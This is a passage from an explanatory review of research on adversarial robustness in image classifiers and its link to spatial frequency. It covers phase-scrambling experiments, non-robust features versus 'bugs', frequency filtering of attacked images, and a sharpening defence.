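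The four correlations are not fully independent. The shares of power add up to 100%, so a fall in one band forces a rise elsewhere. Seven of the ten networks also form a series from early to late brain areas, and any property that changes steadily along the series will correlate with robustness.

### Scrambling the phases outside a band

To test whether the frequencies cause the robustness, Shao and colleagues trained ordinary ResNet-18 networks, without brain data, to favour particular bands. They used 50 ImageNet categories and trained five networks for each condition. Some of the training images kept one band intact and had the phases of all other frequencies scrambled. A wave's phase sets the position of its crests, so scrambling leaves every wave at full strength but moves it to a random place. The new phase at each frequency is

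$$\phi'=\angle\big(M\,e^{i\phi}+(1-M)\,e^{i\phi_r}\big)$$

where φ is the original phase, φ_r is a random one, and ∠ takes the angle of the complex number. The mask M is 1 where the image stays intact and 0 where scrambling is complete.

The group preferred scrambling to filtering because a filter removes a cue from only some of the images, and the network can still use it in the rest. Scrambling keeps the other bands but makes them unreliable. They can still be useful, because every wave keeps its strength, and the strengths alone can differ between classes, as they do for zebras.

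There were four masks:

- The human-channel mask keeps a band about one octave wide, meant to match the band from 28 to 56 cycles.
- The extreme low-frequency mask keeps frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image, with no overlap with the human band.
- The fixed mask has the profile of a Gaussian blur with σ = 1.5 pixels, which reaches half strength at about 28 cycles.
- The mixed mask draws a different blur width for each image.

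The last two masks are modeled on filters from earlier studies that attributed gains in robustness to low frequencies. Because these filters let through part of the human band, the gains might have come from that part instead. If so, networks trained with the fixed and mixed masks should be more robust than those trained with the extreme mask, and the human-channel networks should be the most robust.

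Training towards the human band instead lowered robustness, and scrambling more of the training images lowered it further. The three low-frequency masks left robustness about the same or slightly higher, and the extreme mask was one of the two that helped most. The perturbation spectra had shifted towards the intended bands, so the training had worked by that measure.

The size of the gains is hard to determine because Shao and colleagues show them only in plots. Their text describes the low-frequency networks as comparable to or slightly better than the baseline in one place, and as comparable or lower in another. The area under the curve also drops when a network becomes less accurate overall, so part of the harm from the human-channel mask may not be specific to attacks.

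The human-channel mask may also have been centred too low. The methods section describes it as a Gaussian on a logarithmic frequency axis, centred at 4.5 octaves. If that means a power of two in cycles per image, the unit given there, the centre is about 23 cycles. The mask would then be at least half open from 16 to 32 cycles and only about 16% open at 40, near the middle of the human band. The measured spectra did rise in the human band, so the number may be an error or belong to a different scale. If it is correct, the networks trained mostly on frequencies just below the band that the experiment was meant to test.

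### Controls and limits

The guided networks had shifted towards both the lowest frequencies and the human band, so the benefit might require both shifts. Shao and colleagues tested this by applying the extreme low-frequency mask to some training images and the human-channel mask to others. The networks' spectra shifted towards both bands, but their robustness was again below the baseline.

To test which band a network needs, the group did the reverse and scrambled only the human band. Robustness fell, but it fell further when they scrambled only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles. They also repeated the main experiment with filtered images instead of scrambled ones. Filtering shifted reliance less precisely and did not improve robustness, even with the low-frequency filters.

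The guided networks had started from pretrained weights and the low-frequency networks from scratch, so in the most informative control, the researchers trained new low-frequency networks with the guided networks' recipe. They used the extreme mask, applied to 80% of the training images, and the mixed mask. With the extreme mask, reliance on low frequencies shifted about twice as far as in the guided networks, and with the mixed mask, up to four times as far. The network trained with the extreme mask was no more robust than any guided network, and the one trained with the mixed mask was as robust as the network guided by the lateral occipital area (LO).

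Shao and colleagues call these gains modest for such large shifts, and this mismatch is good evidence that reliance on low frequencies isn't the main reason the guided networks are robust. The gain from the mixed mask may still be worthwhile. LO is sixth in their list of seven areas, and they report that later areas give more robust networks. If the list follows that order, a network trained without any brain data did about as well as most of the guided ones.

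The group also checked whether frequency training makes a network's internal representation more like the brain's. For 1,000 photographs, they computed how different each pair of images was in a network's last hidden layer and in one person's brain responses, then correlated the two sets of differences. Most of the frequency-trained networks stayed close to the baseline. The strong mixed mask slightly increased similarity to V1 and V4, an intermediate area, but the increase was far smaller than in the guided networks. The researchers suggest that frequency training affects which frequencies a network uses but not which features it extracts from them.

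They acknowledge that altering the training images pushes the whole network in one direction, while neurons in a single brain area prefer many different frequencies. Constraints built into the architecture might work better. Li and colleagues had found that a fixed blur layer in front of a network improved its robustness. But Shao and colleagues point out that such a layer also changes the gradients that attacks use, so the gain may partly come from weakening the attack.

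They propose that a network is more robust when its internal representation groups the images of each class tightly and makes them easy to separate from other classes. On this view, that arrangement produces a preference for low frequencies, because coarse shape varies less within a class than fine texture does. In earlier work, guided networks had more compact and separable classes, and networks that copied only the coarse geometry of the brain's responses showed a similar benefit.

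## What adversarial perturbations change in an image

If adversarial perturbations work through a classifier's use of fine detail, they should alter patterns that help to predict the label, and most of those patterns should lie at high frequencies. There is good evidence that common attacks alter predictive patterns. The evidence that these patterns lie at high frequencies is weaker and varies with the network and the dataset.

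### Learning from wrongly labelled images

A perturbation might exploit a flaw peculiar to one trained network, or it might change something that predicts the label in ordinary pictures. To tell these apart, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a useful but non-robust feature satisfies

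$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]<0$$

The left side means that f agrees with the label on average over ordinary images, and the right side means that an attacker with budget ε can make f disagree with it on average.

Their main experiment tests whether such features are enough to train a classifier:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
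2. Pick a different target class for each training image, for example "dog" for a picture of a cat.
3. Change the image very slightly so that the classifier gives it the target label.
4. Save the changed image with the target label, so the cat now counts as a dog.
5. Train a new classifier only on the saved images, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

The saved images look to a person like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The group chose the target classes either at random or by a fixed rule that always gives a class the same target. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad categories.

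| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule makes the task harder. If it labels cat pictures "dog", a network that learned from the visible content would call ordinary cats dogs. To label ordinary cats correctly, the network has to have learned the pattern that the perturbations added to pictures labeled "cat", and that pattern has to occur in unaltered cat pictures too. On CIFAR-10, the new network was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

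The random-label result is higher, but part of it has another explanation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, illustrate this with a robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. With random labels, the feature starts out unrelated to the label. An attack that can change the feature by 0.1 always moves it towards the assigned label, which creates a faint correlation that a network can learn. Under the fixed rule, a cat labelled "dog" still has a value of 0.9, so the feature still points to the wrong class.

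Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10 with ten provably robust features. A linear classifier that used only these features scored 23.5% after training on the random-label images and 6.8%, worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-rule ones. The total accuracy for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, and the 88% that Goh compares with the 23.5% is for Restricted ImageNet. The 23.5% is a lower bound, because a more complex classifier might extract more from robust features, so the fixed-rule result is the stronger evidence.

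Ilyas and colleagues also used the idea to explain why a perturbation computed for one network often fools others, an effect called transfer. They trained five types of network on fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50. When the same types were trained in the ordinary way instead, the ResNet-50's perturbations most often fooled those that had learned most from the fixed-rule images. This suggests that different networks learn some of the same non-robust features. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the random-label version of the experiment to five sets of medical images and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

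### Where the predictive patterns lie in the spectrum

These experiments don't measure frequency, so the patterns the new networks learned could lie anywhere in the spectrum. Yin and colleagues suspected a link between non-robust features and the faint detail in their high-pass images, but did not test it.

A direct test would confine the perturbations to one band, such as frequencies beyond r = 12 in CIFAR-10 images, before building the mislabelled training set. If a network trained on that set did well on ordinary images, the high-frequency part of an attack would carry predictive detail. Repeating the test with a low band would show whether this is particular to high frequencies. No such experiment seems to have been published.

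*Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes attacks on networks trained on high-pass filtered images, using perturbations computed for a network trained on unfiltered images. Accuracy under these attacks was about 10% on CIFAR-10, 20% on SVHN and 50% on a small version of ImageNet, and it hardly changed with the strength of the filter. The paper presents this as evidence that the ordinary network and the high-pass networks share non-robust features at high frequencies. The result is consistent with that, but high-pass networks may also be fragile to any disturbance in the frequencies they depend on. Testing them with random noise of the same strength and spectrum would show how much of the accuracy loss is specific to the attack.

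In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) link non-robust features to frequency without an attack. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and sorted the images by which network labelled them correctly. They assume that the ordinary network used non-robust features on the images that only it got right.

| Which network was right | Images | Ordinary network's accuracy after low-pass filtering |
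|---|---|---|
| Both | 33,071 | 85.1% at r = 50 |
| Only the ordinary network | 5,002 | 23.7% at r = 30 |
| Only the robust network | 2,140 | 31.8% at r = 50 |

The researchers go too far in concluding that the predictions in the middle row rely entirely on high-frequency shortcuts. In a 224-pixel image, a filter at r = 30 removes 94% of the coefficients, including almost all of the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image that people rely on, which means much of the detail it removes is visible. In addition, a second network got the images in that row wrong, so many are probably borderline cases in which any alteration could change the prediction.

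Two of their other findings also fit this explanation. Filtering corrected the ordinary network's errors on nearly a third of the images that only the robust network had classified correctly. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from that group, but others took their place, so the group stayed about the same size. Zhang and colleagues see this as non-robustness moving from image to image, but borderline cases would behave the same way.

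They also moved the high frequencies of images that only the robust network got right onto images that both networks got right. In only 0.17% of cases did the ordinary network then repeat the wrong label it had given the image that supplied the high frequencies. This shows that the effect of fine detail on the network's label depends on the rest of the image. The low rate is less surprising given that the network recognised the receiving images fairly easily from their low frequencies.

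### Perturbations that carry no predictive pattern

Some perturbations fool a network without adding anything that predicts a label. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for perturbations that fool one ResNet-18 but not ten others trained on the same CIFAR-10 images from different random starting points. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with ordinary PGD perturbations and with his own.

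The last two columns of the table describe a network trained on the mislabelled images. Under "Shifted labels", an answer is correct if it is the class the fixed rule assigns, which is what we would expect from a network that learned from the visible content.

| Perturbations | Fool the attacked network | Fool a new network | Accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
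| PGD, maximum norm | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, maximum norm | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 norm | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 norm | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations almost always fool the network they target but rarely fool any other. A network trained on images with these perturbations learns the visible content and nothing useful from the perturbations. An attack on a single network can therefore succeed without changing any detail that helps predict an image's class, at high frequencies or elsewhere.

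Engstrom and colleagues reply that useful non-robust features exist and cause part of the vulnerability, so fixing the bugs would not remove all of it. They say they never meant to rule out adversarial examples that are bugs. They add that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between transfer and predictive features, because the new network learned nothing from the perturbations that did not transfer.

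They also report that networks trained on the fixed-rule images learn the perturbations' patterns better than the visible content. Nakkiran's PGD results agree for the ℓ2 norm, with 33.2% for the perturbations' patterns and 27.3% for the visible content. For the maximum norm, the visible content was higher, at 40.4% against 23.7%. His ℓ2 budget was 2.5, five times the 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over an image, his budget changes each pixel value by about 11/255, and theirs by about 2/255. How much a network learns from the perturbations therefore depends on the attack that made them.

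In another experiment, Nakkiran made a dataset in which no fine detail predicts the label. Every image is all black or all white with slight random noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier that judges brightness can withstand a change of 0.9 in every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training images, including those with wrong labels. It then failed on almost every test image after a change of only 0.01 per pixel. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

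The classes in this dataset differ only in average brightness, the lowest frequency, yet the network became vulnerable. Fine detail may still have played a part. Only the noise distinguishes one black image from another, so a network has to use it to memorise which ones are mislabelled. The experiment thus counts against the idea that vulnerability requires predictive high-frequency detail, but not against the idea that sensitivity to fine detail can cause vulnerability.

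### How common each kind is

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how often ordinary attacks produce each kind of perturbation. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and measured how much the perturbation changed the copies' average output:

$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{\rho}$$

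Here f̃ is the average output of the copies, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how different two sets of class probabilities are. ρ is the usual distance between clean images of the original class and clean images of the target class. A value near 1 means that the copies also classify the attacked image as another class. A value near 0 means that the perturbation affects only the attacked network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

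Researchers attacked CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks with 100-step PGD. At small budgets, a sizeable share of the successful attacks were bugs, rather than changes to features that copies of the network also used. Above a certain budget, most of the successful attacks changed these shared features. For adversarially trained networks, that shift came only at budgets of about 32/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on SVHN. These networks also resisted bugs at small budgets, so adversarial training seems to protect against both kinds of attack.

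The two kinds also respond differently to harmless changes. When the researchers flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured attacked images as in training, ordinary PGD images kept the attacker's label 95% of the time. Images made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 4% of the time and returned to the correct label 86% of the time.

This supports the distinction, but the measure can misclassify some perturbations. It treats any weakness that the copies share as a feature of the data, although networks with the same architecture may share a weakness because of their design. Ortega Caro and colleagues, for example, trace part of the bias towards high-frequency perturbations to small filters. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds lie on a continuum and that their assumption will fail for some architectures. Their measure also doesn't distinguish between frequencies. *Adversarial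 Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause inside the network, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap.

### Whether the features are useful in other kinds of training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a truly useful feature should help with more than classification from labels, since a meaningless pattern planted in training images can also produce correct labels.

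Researchers built training sets from CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. For each original picture, they started with an unrelated image or noise and altered it until a network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to the original. The altered image contains robust features if the network was adversarially trained and non-robust ones if it was trained in the ordinary way. In the second case, an image that started as noise still looks like noise.

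They then trained new networks on these sets, either with labels or without them. Each network trained without labels learned by matching altered copies of the same image (contrastive learning), filling in hidden parts of an image, or removing noise, as diffusion models do. To score each network, they trained a linear classifier on its output and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy reached with a network trained the same way on the original images.

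On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The table gives three of the four scores for TinyImageNet.

| Features in the training images | With labels | Diffusion | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.880 | 0.861 | 0.775 |
| Non-robust | 0.645 | 0.141 | 0.074 |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They also find that adversarial examples transfer well between architectures trained with labels but poorly between networks trained in different ways.

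The scores show that these features are of little use to networks trained without labels. But a network that learns to fill in missing parts gains little from a faint pattern that mainly helps separate cats from dogs. The comparison with planted patterns is also limited, because Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on unaltered photographs. The results narrow their claim to classifiers trained with labels, which include most of the networks in the frequency experiments.

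The same paper weakens another 2019 result. Ilyas and colleagues had trained a classifier in the ordinary way on images containing mainly robust features, and it resisted attacks fairly well, which they took as evidence that vulnerability comes partly from the data. Li and colleagues tested such classifiers with AutoAttack, which is more reliable than PGD. In one comparison at 4/255, accuracy was 14.4% under PGD and 12.4% under AutoAttack. At 8/255, Crawford and colleagues found that a classifier trained on robust features kept 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. By their measure, the images meant to contain mainly robust features still contain non-robust ones, which would explain the gap.

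### Filtering attacked images

Removing part of a perturbation is another way to find out where it does its damage. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* uses this method on four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-28-10, VGG-16 and DenseNet), attacked with 20-step PGD at 8/255. It passes both the attacked and the original images through low-pass filters that let in more and more of the spectrum.

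When the filter kept only the lowest frequencies, the networks scored nearly the same on attacked and original images. As it let in more frequencies, accuracy on the attacked images rose to a peak of around 40% and then fell to 0.0%, while accuracy on the original images kept rising to its normal level. The curves had the same shape on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet and with three other attacks, including FGSM and AutoAttack.

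The rise and fall occur because each added band brings in more of the picture, which helps the network, and more of the perturbation, which hurts it. In these networks, the harm begins to outweigh the benefit somewhere in the middle of the spectrum.

Removing a perturbation's high frequencies can restore the right label even when they caused only half the damage. Suppose a network gives the right label by a margin of 1, and a perturbation lowers that margin by 0.7 through its low frequencies and by another 0.7 through its high ones. Removing either part leaves a loss of 0.7, so the label is right again. Judging by a low-pass test alone, we would wrongly attribute all the damage to the high frequencies.

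In a better test, the researchers combined the frequencies inside a cutoff from either the attacked image or its original with those outside the cutoff from the other, so that no band was missing and the input looked normal. The attacked image's middle and high frequencies caused most of the attack's effect on an ordinary ResNet-18, while its low and middle frequencies did so on an adversarially trained one. This is good evidence that, on CIFAR-10, PGD perturbations against ordinary convolutional networks work mostly through middle and high frequencies.

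Transformers gave a different result. When the filter let in only low frequencies, ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B were already 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on attacked images than on the originals. The study concludes that attacks on Transformers work mainly through low and middle frequencies.

The paper also shows average spectra of original and attacked images, which differ most at high frequencies. This is weaker evidence because the plots show the logarithm of the ratio between the two spectra. Photographs are weakest at high frequencies, so a perturbation with the same strength at every frequency would stand out most there in such a plot.

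The researchers suggest that filtering out the middle and high frequencies can "effectively alleviate" the vulnerability of convolutional networks. The peak of 40% doesn't justify this claim, because the attacker in this experiment did not know about the filter. An attacker who does can put the whole perturbation budget into the frequencies the filter lets through. PGD defeated the MobileNetV1 that Zhang, Luo and colleagues retrained on low-pass photographs in this way.

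### Attacks confined to low frequencies

Perturbations can fool a classifier without using high frequencies. Low-frequency PGD fooled models that combine images with text almost as often as high-frequency PGD did, and the ImageNet networks that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested were easier to fool at low frequencies than at high ones.

Yin and colleagues, among others, found that on CIFAR-10, unrestricted attacks on ordinary networks favour high frequencies, while attacks on adversarially trained networks shift towards low frequencies. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) also reports that 20-step PGD attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-20 changed mainly the low frequencies.

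Training can also reduce low-frequency weaknesses. Maiya and colleagues divided the spectrum into four equal bands and trained networks on adversarial perturbations confined to one band at a time. On every dataset they tried, each network resisted attacks in the band it was trained on, including the lowest. Yin and colleagues had found that training on fog-like noise did not help against fog, but their noise was random, so it did not target a network's weak points.

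An attacker can therefore create adversarial examples without changing high frequencies. But against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, high-frequency changes are often the smallest ones that fool it, which would explain why so many perturbations on that dataset contain them.

### Sharpening an image before an attack

Most defences based on frequency remove fine detail. Liang and Pun (2026), in *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, strengthen it instead. They alter the image before an attacker gets it and leave the classifier unchanged:

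$$x_r=\text{clip}\big(x+\alpha\,(K*x)\big)$$

K is a 3 by 3 Laplacian kernel, which responds to the difference between a pixel and its eight neighbours. α sets the strength of the sharpening, and clipping keeps pixels within the valid range. With the usual kernel (8 in the centre and −1 around it) and α = 0.25, the amplitude of a wave along a row of a 224-pixel image grows by 6% at 10 cycles per image, 44% at 28 and 300% at 112. Sharpening therefore strengthens visible edges as well as the faintest detail.

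Liang and Pun computed perturbations for ten networks, averaged them for each image, and compared the average with the image's own Laplacian response, which captures fine detail. The cosine similarity was about −0.2, so the averaged perturbations tended to weaken that detail. For perturbations from a single network, the similarity was close to zero.

A similarity of 0.2 is far more than chance would produce in an image with about 150,000 values, but it accounts for only about 4% of the averaged perturbation's energy. In the fifth of the image with the strongest detail, the similarity approached 0.3, which corresponds to nearly 9%. These figures are too small to support Liang and Pun's description of high-frequency detail as a "critical component" of the networks' shared vulnerability.

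To test the defence, they attacked the sharpened images with perturbations computed on one network and measured how often these fooled other networks. The perturbation budgets ranged from 4/255 to 16/255.

| Attack | Effect of sharpening on attack success |
|---|---|
| Computed on one network, any wrong label counts | Down 12.7 points on average |
| Computed on several networks together | Down 14.7 points on average |
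| Aimed at one particular wrong label | From 10.7% to 4.1% |
| Against adversarially trained networks | From 12.1% to 10.3% |

Sharpening changed accuracy on unattacked images by an average of only 0.2% at α = 0.1 and 1.5% at α = 0.25. The protection also persisted after JPEG compression of the sharpened images.

The result fits the earlier two-number example, in which a classifier could safely rely on a cue stronger than the attacker's budget. Sharpening strengthens fine cues without making the classifier rely on them less, which should not help if relying on high frequencies is harmful in itself. This suggests that fine cues are easy to attack because they are faint.

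Sharpening also raises the contrast of edges, so it may help simply because a network is more confident about a crisper picture. Strengthening the low frequencies by a comparable amount would show whether the benefit is specific to fine detail. Liang and Pun tested the defence only against attacks transferred from other networks. An attacker with access to the classifier itself could compute a new perturbation for the sharpened image.
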